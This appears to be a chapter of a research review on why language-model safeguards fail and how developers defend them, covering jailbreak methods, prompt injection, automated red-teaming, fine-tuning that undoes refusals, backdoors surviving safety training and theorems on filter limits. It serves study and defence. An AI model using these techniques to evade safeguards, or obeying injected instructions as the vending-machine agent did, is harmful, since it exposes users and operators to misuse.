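Developers can also use more computation each time a model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they reply, and developers can let them do so for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

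Longer reasoning helped the defender most when the right answer was unambiguous. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with text meant to make it answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages. A little reasoning sometimes made an attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

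Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
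| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the number of attempts people needed, but that number did not rise steadily between the second and fourth levels. A determined attacker can easily make 23 attempts.

Extra reasoning did not help when it was unclear what the model should refuse. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking model harmful requests and let it reword them in any way that might still produce relevant information. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by the target model, often by removing the obvious sign of bad intent. They attribute this to the test counting as harmful some answers that OpenAI's policies allowed. More reasoning cannot lead a model to the correct decision if its rules don't settle the case, which limits the method for dual-use subjects such as chemistry, where the same facts can serve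 harmless and harmful purposes.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead, although o1-preview was much more resistant. Developers could watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of such an attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open-weight models, but only when the attacker had no access to the intermediate steps. When the attacker had access, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

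*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. This may help explain the mixed results in AISI and Gray Swan's contest, where reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning costs the developer money on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. But it also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas most defences make them slightly worse.

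### Automation on both sides

AI agents can now improve attack algorithms as well as run them. More computation still makes attackers more successful, as it did when Google's team of attacking agents targeted Gemini 4 Argon. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against a series of increasingly robust targets, and the attacker succeeded against leading models, including some that were not used in its training.

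Developers can use the same tools. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, companies and researchers now commonly use automated attackers to generate examples for adversarial training. Training one attacking model for many tasks is more efficient than searching from scratch for each injection, because the model can reuse what it has learned.

Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-Red, the largest published example, with about as much computation as the company used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. In earlier, smaller experiments, defending models became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they faced a fixed one. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it had only one defending model to attack, but a varied group pushed it to look for each model's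 particular weakness.

Wallace and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from adapting, beyond what it gains from repeated tries. They gave one attacker a number of independent attempts and let another use the same number of queries to revise its attack after each reply. Revision worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had in scenarios from an earlier public contest. It also beat a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

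Training on such attacks seems to have made OpenAI's models much more robust. One kind of injection that GPT-Red found imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had no training against GPT-Red or its predecessors, resisted these attacks 5.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the whole improvement. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, on a test of injections that come directly from the user, GPT-5.6 also failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier.

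Developers have some advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders can't use it. During training, GPT-Red often had access to everything the defending model did and to the probability of each piece of its output, which customers usually don't. The company can also repair a weakness before anyone else finds it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks in this way to protect an agent that browses the web for its user.

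The protection is narrower for other kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computation equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is about 80 years on a single chip. The company planned to continue the searches after release.

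Few attackers could match that spending, but the slope Howe and colleagues measured suggests they may not have to. OpenAI's tests show attacks succeeding less often on each new model, but to estimate the slope for a chat model, researchers would also have to measure how much more computation an attacker needs to restore the old success rate.

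## Why might refusals added after pretraining be easy to undo?

Adversarial training can make a model much harder to attack, but it starts from a model that can already produce harmful answers. Critics of post-hoc repair see this starting point as its basic weakness. Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining gives a model the ability to produce harmful content.
2. Post-training changes when the model uses this ability, mainly by teaching it to refuse certain requests.
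3. The ability itself stays in the weights.
4. An attacker therefore only has to change when the model uses the ability, which is much easier than creating it.

Researchers can check the claim about pretraining by giving base models harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. The base versions gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 requests, while the versions with refusal training did so at most about 2% of the time. It is harder to establish whether refusal training leaves the ability to give harmful answers intact, and how easily an attacker can bring it back.

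### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, one of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against one another. One kind of jailbreak tells the model to open its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and in pretraining text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4. Another kind of jailbreak forbids the usual wording of refusals. When the researchers reversed its rules, they got no harmful answers, so the attack depended on what the rules required and not just on their unusual format.

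The other reason is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a model may have learned from the web to read Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, while its safety training included no harmful requests encoded this way. It can then understand such a request and answer it without refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all leading models at the time. Attacks based on the two ideas worked on all 32 requests chosen from the companies' own red-teaming, and on more than 96% of the requests overall. The researchers counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

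Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. Making a model larger does not remove a conflict between its training goals, and a more capable model may gain skills that safety training has not covered. They argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Developers can respond to mismatched generalisation by broadening safety training, for example to include encoded requests, but they may struggle to cover every combination of attack techniques. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that attacks a model resists separately can succeed together.

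### A wrapper around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to an existing ability in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used tiny models whose abilities they knew exactly. They wrote abilities directly into the weights of some models and had others learn them from artificial text. A typical task was to count how often a particular letter appeared in a string.

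Suppose a model can count a's, and researchers fine-tune it to count b's on strings that always contain three more b's than a's. The model can get every training example right by counting the a's and adding three. If it learns this shortcut, it will wrongly answer seven for a string with four of each letter. Jain and colleagues call such a small change a "wrapper". The fine-tuned model calculates g(f(x)), where f is the original ability and g is the wrapper.

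They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability. Deleting a few weights or neurons often brought back the old behaviour, and they could still recover the old answers from the model's activations with a linear probe. A little further training also revived abilities that seemed to have disappeared. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

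These experiments are the most direct evidence that abilities survive fine-tuning, but they used models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. Jain and colleagues also studied only fine-tuning that makes small adjustments to the weights, often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining. Small adjustments are common practice, but larger ones might change the models more.

Evidence from large models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. For example, AISI's universal jailbreaks could not have extracted such accurate answers if refusal training had erased the knowledge. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, warns against concluding that post-training affects only style. Researchers have traced refusals to a few components in some models, but this does not show that safety as a whole works like an added filter.

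### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues measured where in an answer refusal training makes a difference. They paired each of the 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave the request and the first part of the answer to both the base model and the refusal-trained model, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

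D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the refusal-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the predictions are identical.

For example, suppose a base model begins its response by complying 90% of the time and refusing the other 10%, and training raises the refusal rate to 99%. The divergence at that point is about 2.2. Suppose also that, halfway through a harmful answer, training raises the chance that the model stops rather than continues only from 10% to 15%. The divergence there is about 0.01.

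In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

The opening words of an answer strongly affect the rest of it. More than 96% of the two models' responses to the harmful requests began with one of a few stock refusal phrases. When Qi and colleagues forced the base models to start with such a phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin. But when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained Llama went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the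 time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

A model can be very unlikely to write a harmful answer and still be easy to push into finishing one. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer to request x, then

P(whole answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of answer | x, h₁).

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is 1. In that case, an attacker who supplies h₁ removes the only obstacle.

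Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalises it there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the same pattern mathematically. A base model already tends to continue whatever it has started, so standard fine-tuning makes only small adjustments at later tokens. Under the paper's assumptions, this remains true over many training steps.

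An attacker who can fine-tune the model can quickly undo its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests and answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Six updates could hardly have taught the model much about the 11 kinds of harm in the test, so most of what it wrote must have come from earlier training.

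Refusal-trained models may hold more information about harm than their refusals show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through answers and examined the activations that followed. The longer the answer, the more clearly these activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones. A model can therefore represent an answer as harmful while continuing to write it, and a defence could use that signal to stop the answer.

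### Why a small dataset might lose its hold

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of refusals to the small amount of data used to train them. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits.

Let D₁ be a large pretraining dataset, D₂ a much smaller alignment dataset, which teaches the model to behave as its developers want, and D₃ a still smaller set of new training data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As D₃ grows, both get worse, at rates related by

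dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|.

Θ means that the two sides are equal to within a constant factor. Suppose a developer uses 10 trillion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for alignment, so k is 1,000. If new training worsens the model's fit to the pretraining data by 0.001 units, it worsens the fit to the alignment data by about one unit, leaving aside the constant. Ji and colleagues call this "elasticity" and compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

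The theorem depends on strong simplifications. It assumes, for example, that the frequencies of different texts follow a particular distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. The effect of a small amount of safety text would therefore be just as easy to undo if the developer mixed it into pretraining. The theorem supports using more safety data, but gives no reason to think using it earlier would help.

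Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Returning to an earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the training loss, but the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

In another experiment, the researchers trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results suggest that adding a few thousand more examples of the same kind will not make refusals last. They don't show whether a far larger alignment dataset would, because even 10,000 examples are negligible compared with trillions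 of tokens of pretraining text.

Behaviour added late can sometimes be durable. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that implanted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour, have survived supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Researchers implanted these backdoors after pretraining, with far less data than pretraining used. The backdoors may have lasted because the later safety training did not include the trigger. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers, by contrast, is training directly against its refusals.

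### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

Refusals can also weaken by accident when a customer fine-tunes a model for ordinary work. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data contained nothing harmful. Most of the increase came almost immediately. In one run, the rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600.

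The researchers suspect that the model's polite openings are partly responsible. Post-training makes a chatbot very likely to begin helpful answers with a stock phrase, but the answers in a summary dataset begin with the summary itself. Training on that dataset therefore causes large adjustments at the first few tokens, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals.

If so, gentler training should help. Qi and colleagues tried starting with very small adjustments and increasing them over the first ten updates. They also tested a training method that protects the first five tokens. It multiplies each token's adjustment by

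w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_old is the probability the original model gave to the training token and p_new is its current probability. At the start the two are equal, so w = 1. If the probability has risen tenfold, w falls to about 0.02 when β is 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens. For later tokens β is 0.1, and w falls only to about 0.89. The method therefore almost stops further change to the opening while letting the rest of the answer adapt.

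The table shows how often Llama 2 gave harmful answers after each kind of training.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Gradual start | Gradual start and protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

A gradual start prevented most of the accidental damage but did nothing against deliberate training on harmful answers. Even ordinary training on the harmless datasets did little damage to Gemma, with a rate of at most 2.9%, though the researchers also used smaller adjustments for it. Accidental erosion therefore seems to depend heavily on the training settings.

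Protecting the opening also stopped the deliberate attack, but it modestly reduced the model's performance. Its score in school mathematics, for example, was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This protection works only if the developer runs the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the ordinary method. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could also repair the model afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) reports a repair that kept responses safe at least 98.7% of the time, even after 30 passes through a customer's data. Older repairs were erratic. As the number of passes grew, the safety rate fell from 36% to 23% with one and rose from 44% to 83% with another.

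### Training refusals to go deeper

If refusals are shallow because training never shows a model how to stop halfway, developers can add examples that do. Qi and colleagues created 256 sets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, and used them as follows:

1. Half of the time, give the model only the request. Otherwise, add the first part of the harmful answer, with a random length of 1 to 100 tokens.
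2. Train the model to produce the refusal from that point, even if this means breaking off in mid-sentence.
3. Mix in harmless requests, with the model's own earlier answers as the target, so that its ordinary behaviour changes little.

This extra training increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens. It also made Llama 2 more robust. The table compares the rates of harmful answers on the same 330 requests.

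| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an automatically found string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many settings for the randomness of answers | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |

On a test of ordinary helpfulness, the share of answers preferred to an older model's fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The method worked best against the attack that most resembled its training examples. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks might defeat it, as they defeated circuit breaking, which also aimed to stop harmful answers partway through.

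Later methods have also reached deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with models that had standard training on preferred and rejected answers. The staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole answer and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) treats shallow refusals as a sign that training is unfinished.

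### Reasoning about written rules

Most safety training gives a model examples of good and bad answers, from which it has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. The company used it for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it harmful and harmless requests together with the relevant safety rules, and have it reason about the rules before answering.
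3. Keep the best results, as judged by another model that can see the rules, and delete the rules from the requests.
4. Train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them.
5. Improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, using the judging model's scores as part of the reward.

This could reduce mismatched generalisation, because a rule can cover a request that looks unlike any training example. In an example OpenAI published, its o1 model decoded a request written in a cipher, identified the attempt to get round the rules and refused. OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than three other leading models and refused harmless requests less often. However, o1 differed from those models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

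In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried a similar method on six small models, using reasoning written by larger ones. They attacked two of the models with a program that revised its jailbreaks after each reply. Compared with ordinary instruction training, the method reduced the program's success rate from 88% to 68% against a model with one billion parameters, and from 68% to 18% against one with seven billion.

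The harmful answers that remained after this training resembled the models' earlier behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each request and chose the one whose activations were least like the earlier model's, average attack success fell by about a third. This suggests that the training had hidden the old behaviour without replacing it. But the earlier models had already had ordinary post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that the behaviour came from pretraining.

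Other reasoning methods also change answers well beyond the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that its trained model diverged sharply from the base model throughout answers to safety-related requests, but changed little on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it replies. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, which shows that the decision affects the reply. Anyone who can edit the model's reasoning could therefore target the decision.

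### Is post-training itself the problem?

If post-training inherently produced shallow refusals, different methods should leave them similarly fragile. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by applying three methods to the same base models. For Gemma 2 9B, fragility varied considerably with the method.

| Training | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests |
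|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Example answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Example answers with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Training on preferred and rejected answers also gave the lowest jailbreak rates on the two other models, though it required a somewhat different set of examples. In Llama and Qwen models, training with reasoning built up the refusal signal gradually across the layers, while the other methods made it peak in the middle layers. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method that spreads refusal across many components, preserves general ability and allows small corrections, but none of the three methods they tested did all of this.

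These differences, and the effect of only 256 recovery examples, are good evidence that shallow refusals result largely from how developers have done post-training. Broader examples, different rewards and reasoning can make refusals reach further into an answer.

However, none of these methods tries to remove the underlying ability. Deeper refusals make it harder for someone who controls only the prompt to use that ability, but they offer much less protection against someone who can retrain the model. Llama 2 with recovery training still gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Its developers might do better with far more safety training, but the experiments here used small models and at most tens of thousands of examples. OpenAI has spent much more on training against GPT-Red, but its tests of the resulting model measured resistance to malicious text,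 not to fine-tuning.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how behaviour forms during training instead of relying on fixes to finished models. With that knowledge, developers could step in before an unwanted ability is established. To test whether this would also make safety last longer, researchers can change what a model learns in pretraining and then try to restore the missing ability.

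## Is there a proof that training a model to refuse cannot be enough?

Several theorems show that some attack will always get past a particular kind of safeguard. Each depends on assumptions that commercial chatbots may not meet, so none settles the question for them. The theorems also don't establish how hard the attack would be to find.

### A small weight on harmful behaviour

The theorem that bears most directly on refusal training comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

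P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The ill-behaved component P₋ and the well-behaved component P₊ each assign a probability to every possible text. The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before the model has read a prompt, and refusal training makes α very small.

A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the prompt is under P₋ than under P₊. Suppose that each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as likely under P₋. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

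(α / (1 − α)) · e^(βn).

The prompt's effect grows exponentially with its length, so even a tiny α offers little protection. The table shows how many sentences a prompt needs to bring the ill-behaved component to 99% of the weight.

| Starting weight α | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| One in a million | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| One in a million million | 33 | 7 | 2 |

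With β = 1, if training makes harmful behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker needs only 14 more sentences. Only α = 0 prevents the attack, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

The theorem itself does not need every sentence to have the same effect. It assumes that, in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ by more than β on average, however long the text already is. It also assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and require P₋'s average score to stay at or below some negative number γ. For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

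(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 20 sentences when α is one in a million and 34 when it is one in a million million, almost the same as in the simple version. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a whole answer.

Common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't rule out the attack. If the developer places protective text before the user's, the attacker has to add text roughly in proportion to its length. Refusals earlier in a conversation also favour P₊, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. A developer could generate N answers and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds only ln(N)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or about seven for 1,000 answers when β = 1.

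Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 models, using personality traits and opinions instead of dangerous knowledge. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted trait and used its text as prompts. The 13-billion-parameter chat model took on the trait after a few sentences of this text, close to the three they predicted from their fitted values.

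Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model. They conjecture that refusal training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. In the formula, a fivefold rise in β would cancel the benefit of cutting α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

### Do real models fit the assumptions?

Any model's output can be written as a mixture, for instance by grouping the sources of its training text. The strong assumption is that the ill-behaved part keeps a fixed weight and stays ill-behaved no matter how long the text gets.

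Suppose that P₋ writes only harmful sentences and has a weight of one in a million. For any n, the whole model must then have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing n harmful sentences in a row. A model that follows each harmful sentence with another 99% of the time cannot do this, because 0.99^n falls below one in a million at n = 1,375. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that model, so it doesn't rule out training that would make the model safe, though the model isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't apply. The recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used, for instance, taught Llama 2 to abandon most harmful answers partway through.

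Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether models respond to prompts as Bayes' rule predicts. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, they gave seven chat models growing numbers of examples of a behaviour and fitted a Bayesian formula to the results. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it out. These results are consistent with the mixture picture but don't prove it, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about equally well.

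Their experiments with toy models point to a possible limit of the theory. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weights, but training on preferred and rejected examples also changed what the models had learned about each pattern. Heavier post-training might therefore do more than reduce α.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, explain why ordinary post-training does not bring harmful answers to zero. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

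p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/λ),

where p_old is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. An answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible. If a safe answer earns 2 points more than a harmful one and λ is 0.1, training cuts the harmful answer's relative odds by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If α fell by the same factor, an attacker with β = 1 would need only 20 more sentences.

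Su and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not use a mixture. They divide a prompt into a topic and its wording, and let the attacker change only the wording. A jailbreak becomes more likely the further rewording shifts the model's answers, and the more the possible harmful answers outnumber the safe ones. However, the theorem assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers in place, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Their remedy compares the model with a starting model that is given a safer version of each harmful request. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 42.0% to 37.0%.

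### Filters that judge meaning

Developers can use a filter to try to catch what the model fails to refuse. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is malicious. A filter therefore cannot recognise every piece of malware a chatbot might write. The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that real malware is also hard to detect.

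Their next result does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its answer with any reversible code the user chooses, and the filter sees only the encoded answer. For any harmless text, some code turns a forbidden answer into that text. A filter that doesn't know the code must therefore block everything or allow everything.

The proof does not cover a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Models also make mistakes when they use complicated codes, although Glukhov and colleagues expect them to make fewer as they improve and gain access to tools.

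Instead of using codes, an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but many of its components also appear in legitimate software. Someone could request these components in separate conversations and then combine them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can classify every answer correctly and still miss the attack.

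Splitting a harmful request into harmless parts works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to assemble the answers. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any text from single letters, but would already have to know the text to put them in the right order. The attack therefore helps skilled attackers more than beginners. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and also control access and monitor users' activity over time.

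### Filters weaker than the model

Companies want filters to use much less computation than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can make a filter fail. Their main theorem assumes that "time-lock puzzles" exist. The creator of such a puzzle can lock a message in it quickly, but anyone else needs a long, fixed amount of computation to open it. Using more computers doesn't speed this up, because each step depends on the one before.

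The best-known design requires the solver to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times in succession, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two large primes. The creator knows these primes and can take a shortcut, while everyone else apparently has to do all t squarings in order. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request in a puzzle, then hide the puzzle in text that a fast filter cannot distinguish from ordinary prompts. They construct a model that has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. Another version of the theorem applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker.

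The main theorem shows only that a model with this weakness exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as true of any system that relies on filters. But the article also reports that researchers exploited the gap in computing power on several public chat services, so the problem also affects systems in real use.

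Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, but it applies only to harm that neither the model nor the filter can directly assess. A business plan with hidden consequences could be an example. The result is less relevant to weapons instructions, which have to be understandable to be useful.

They conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. This is an argument against relying on external filters, not against post-training. It also doesn't rule out Anthropic's linear probe, because the probe reads the model's activations.

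The theorems on models and filters also do not prove that using both together cannot be enough. An attacker facing both safeguards needs one prompt that defeats both. The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem consist of text typical of the ill-behaved component, which a filter might easily notice.

### Two broader claims

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) objects that earlier impossibility results rely on strong assumptions, and offers a proof that assumes only that AI systems compute. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev concludes that any set of safeguards will miss some harmful prompts.

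The proof does not establish Vassilev's conclusion. It shows that the safeguard cannot verify that no program shorter than a certain length can produce a particular forbidden prompt. This concerns how far a computer could compress the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocks everything could not verify the statement either, but it would still stop every harmful prompt. The conclusion may still be true of filters that let useful requests through, but it needs a different proof.

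*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) argues that one set of weights cannot exactly match two different targets, one for harmful inputs and another for harmless ones. It assumes that the network is an analytic function, one so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere in the connected space around it. A network that exactly matched the target for harmful inputs in their region would therefore have to match that same target on harmless inputs.

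The argument depends mainly on the word "exactly". The function 1 / (1 + e^(−100x)) is analytic, yet it is within 10^−43 of 0 at x = −1 and equally close to 1 at x = 1. Any developer would be satisfied with a model that separated harmful from harmless requests this well.

### Guarantees for defenders

Some theorems give guarantees to the defender. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

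1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have given this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer fails, try again, and give no answer after R failures.

Suppose two of three models are safe and each gives a particular answer with probability 0.001, while the third gives it with probability 0.1. The chance of accepting it is 0.001 / 0.034, or about 3%. In general, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If R is 10 and the two safe models each have a one-in-a-million risk, that risk is at most one in 100,000, however bad the third model is.

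This works well against a backdoor hidden in one model, but less well against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. The system may also refuse too often, since two safe models can word their answers very differently. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a modified method that is meant to reduce these refusals and also excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

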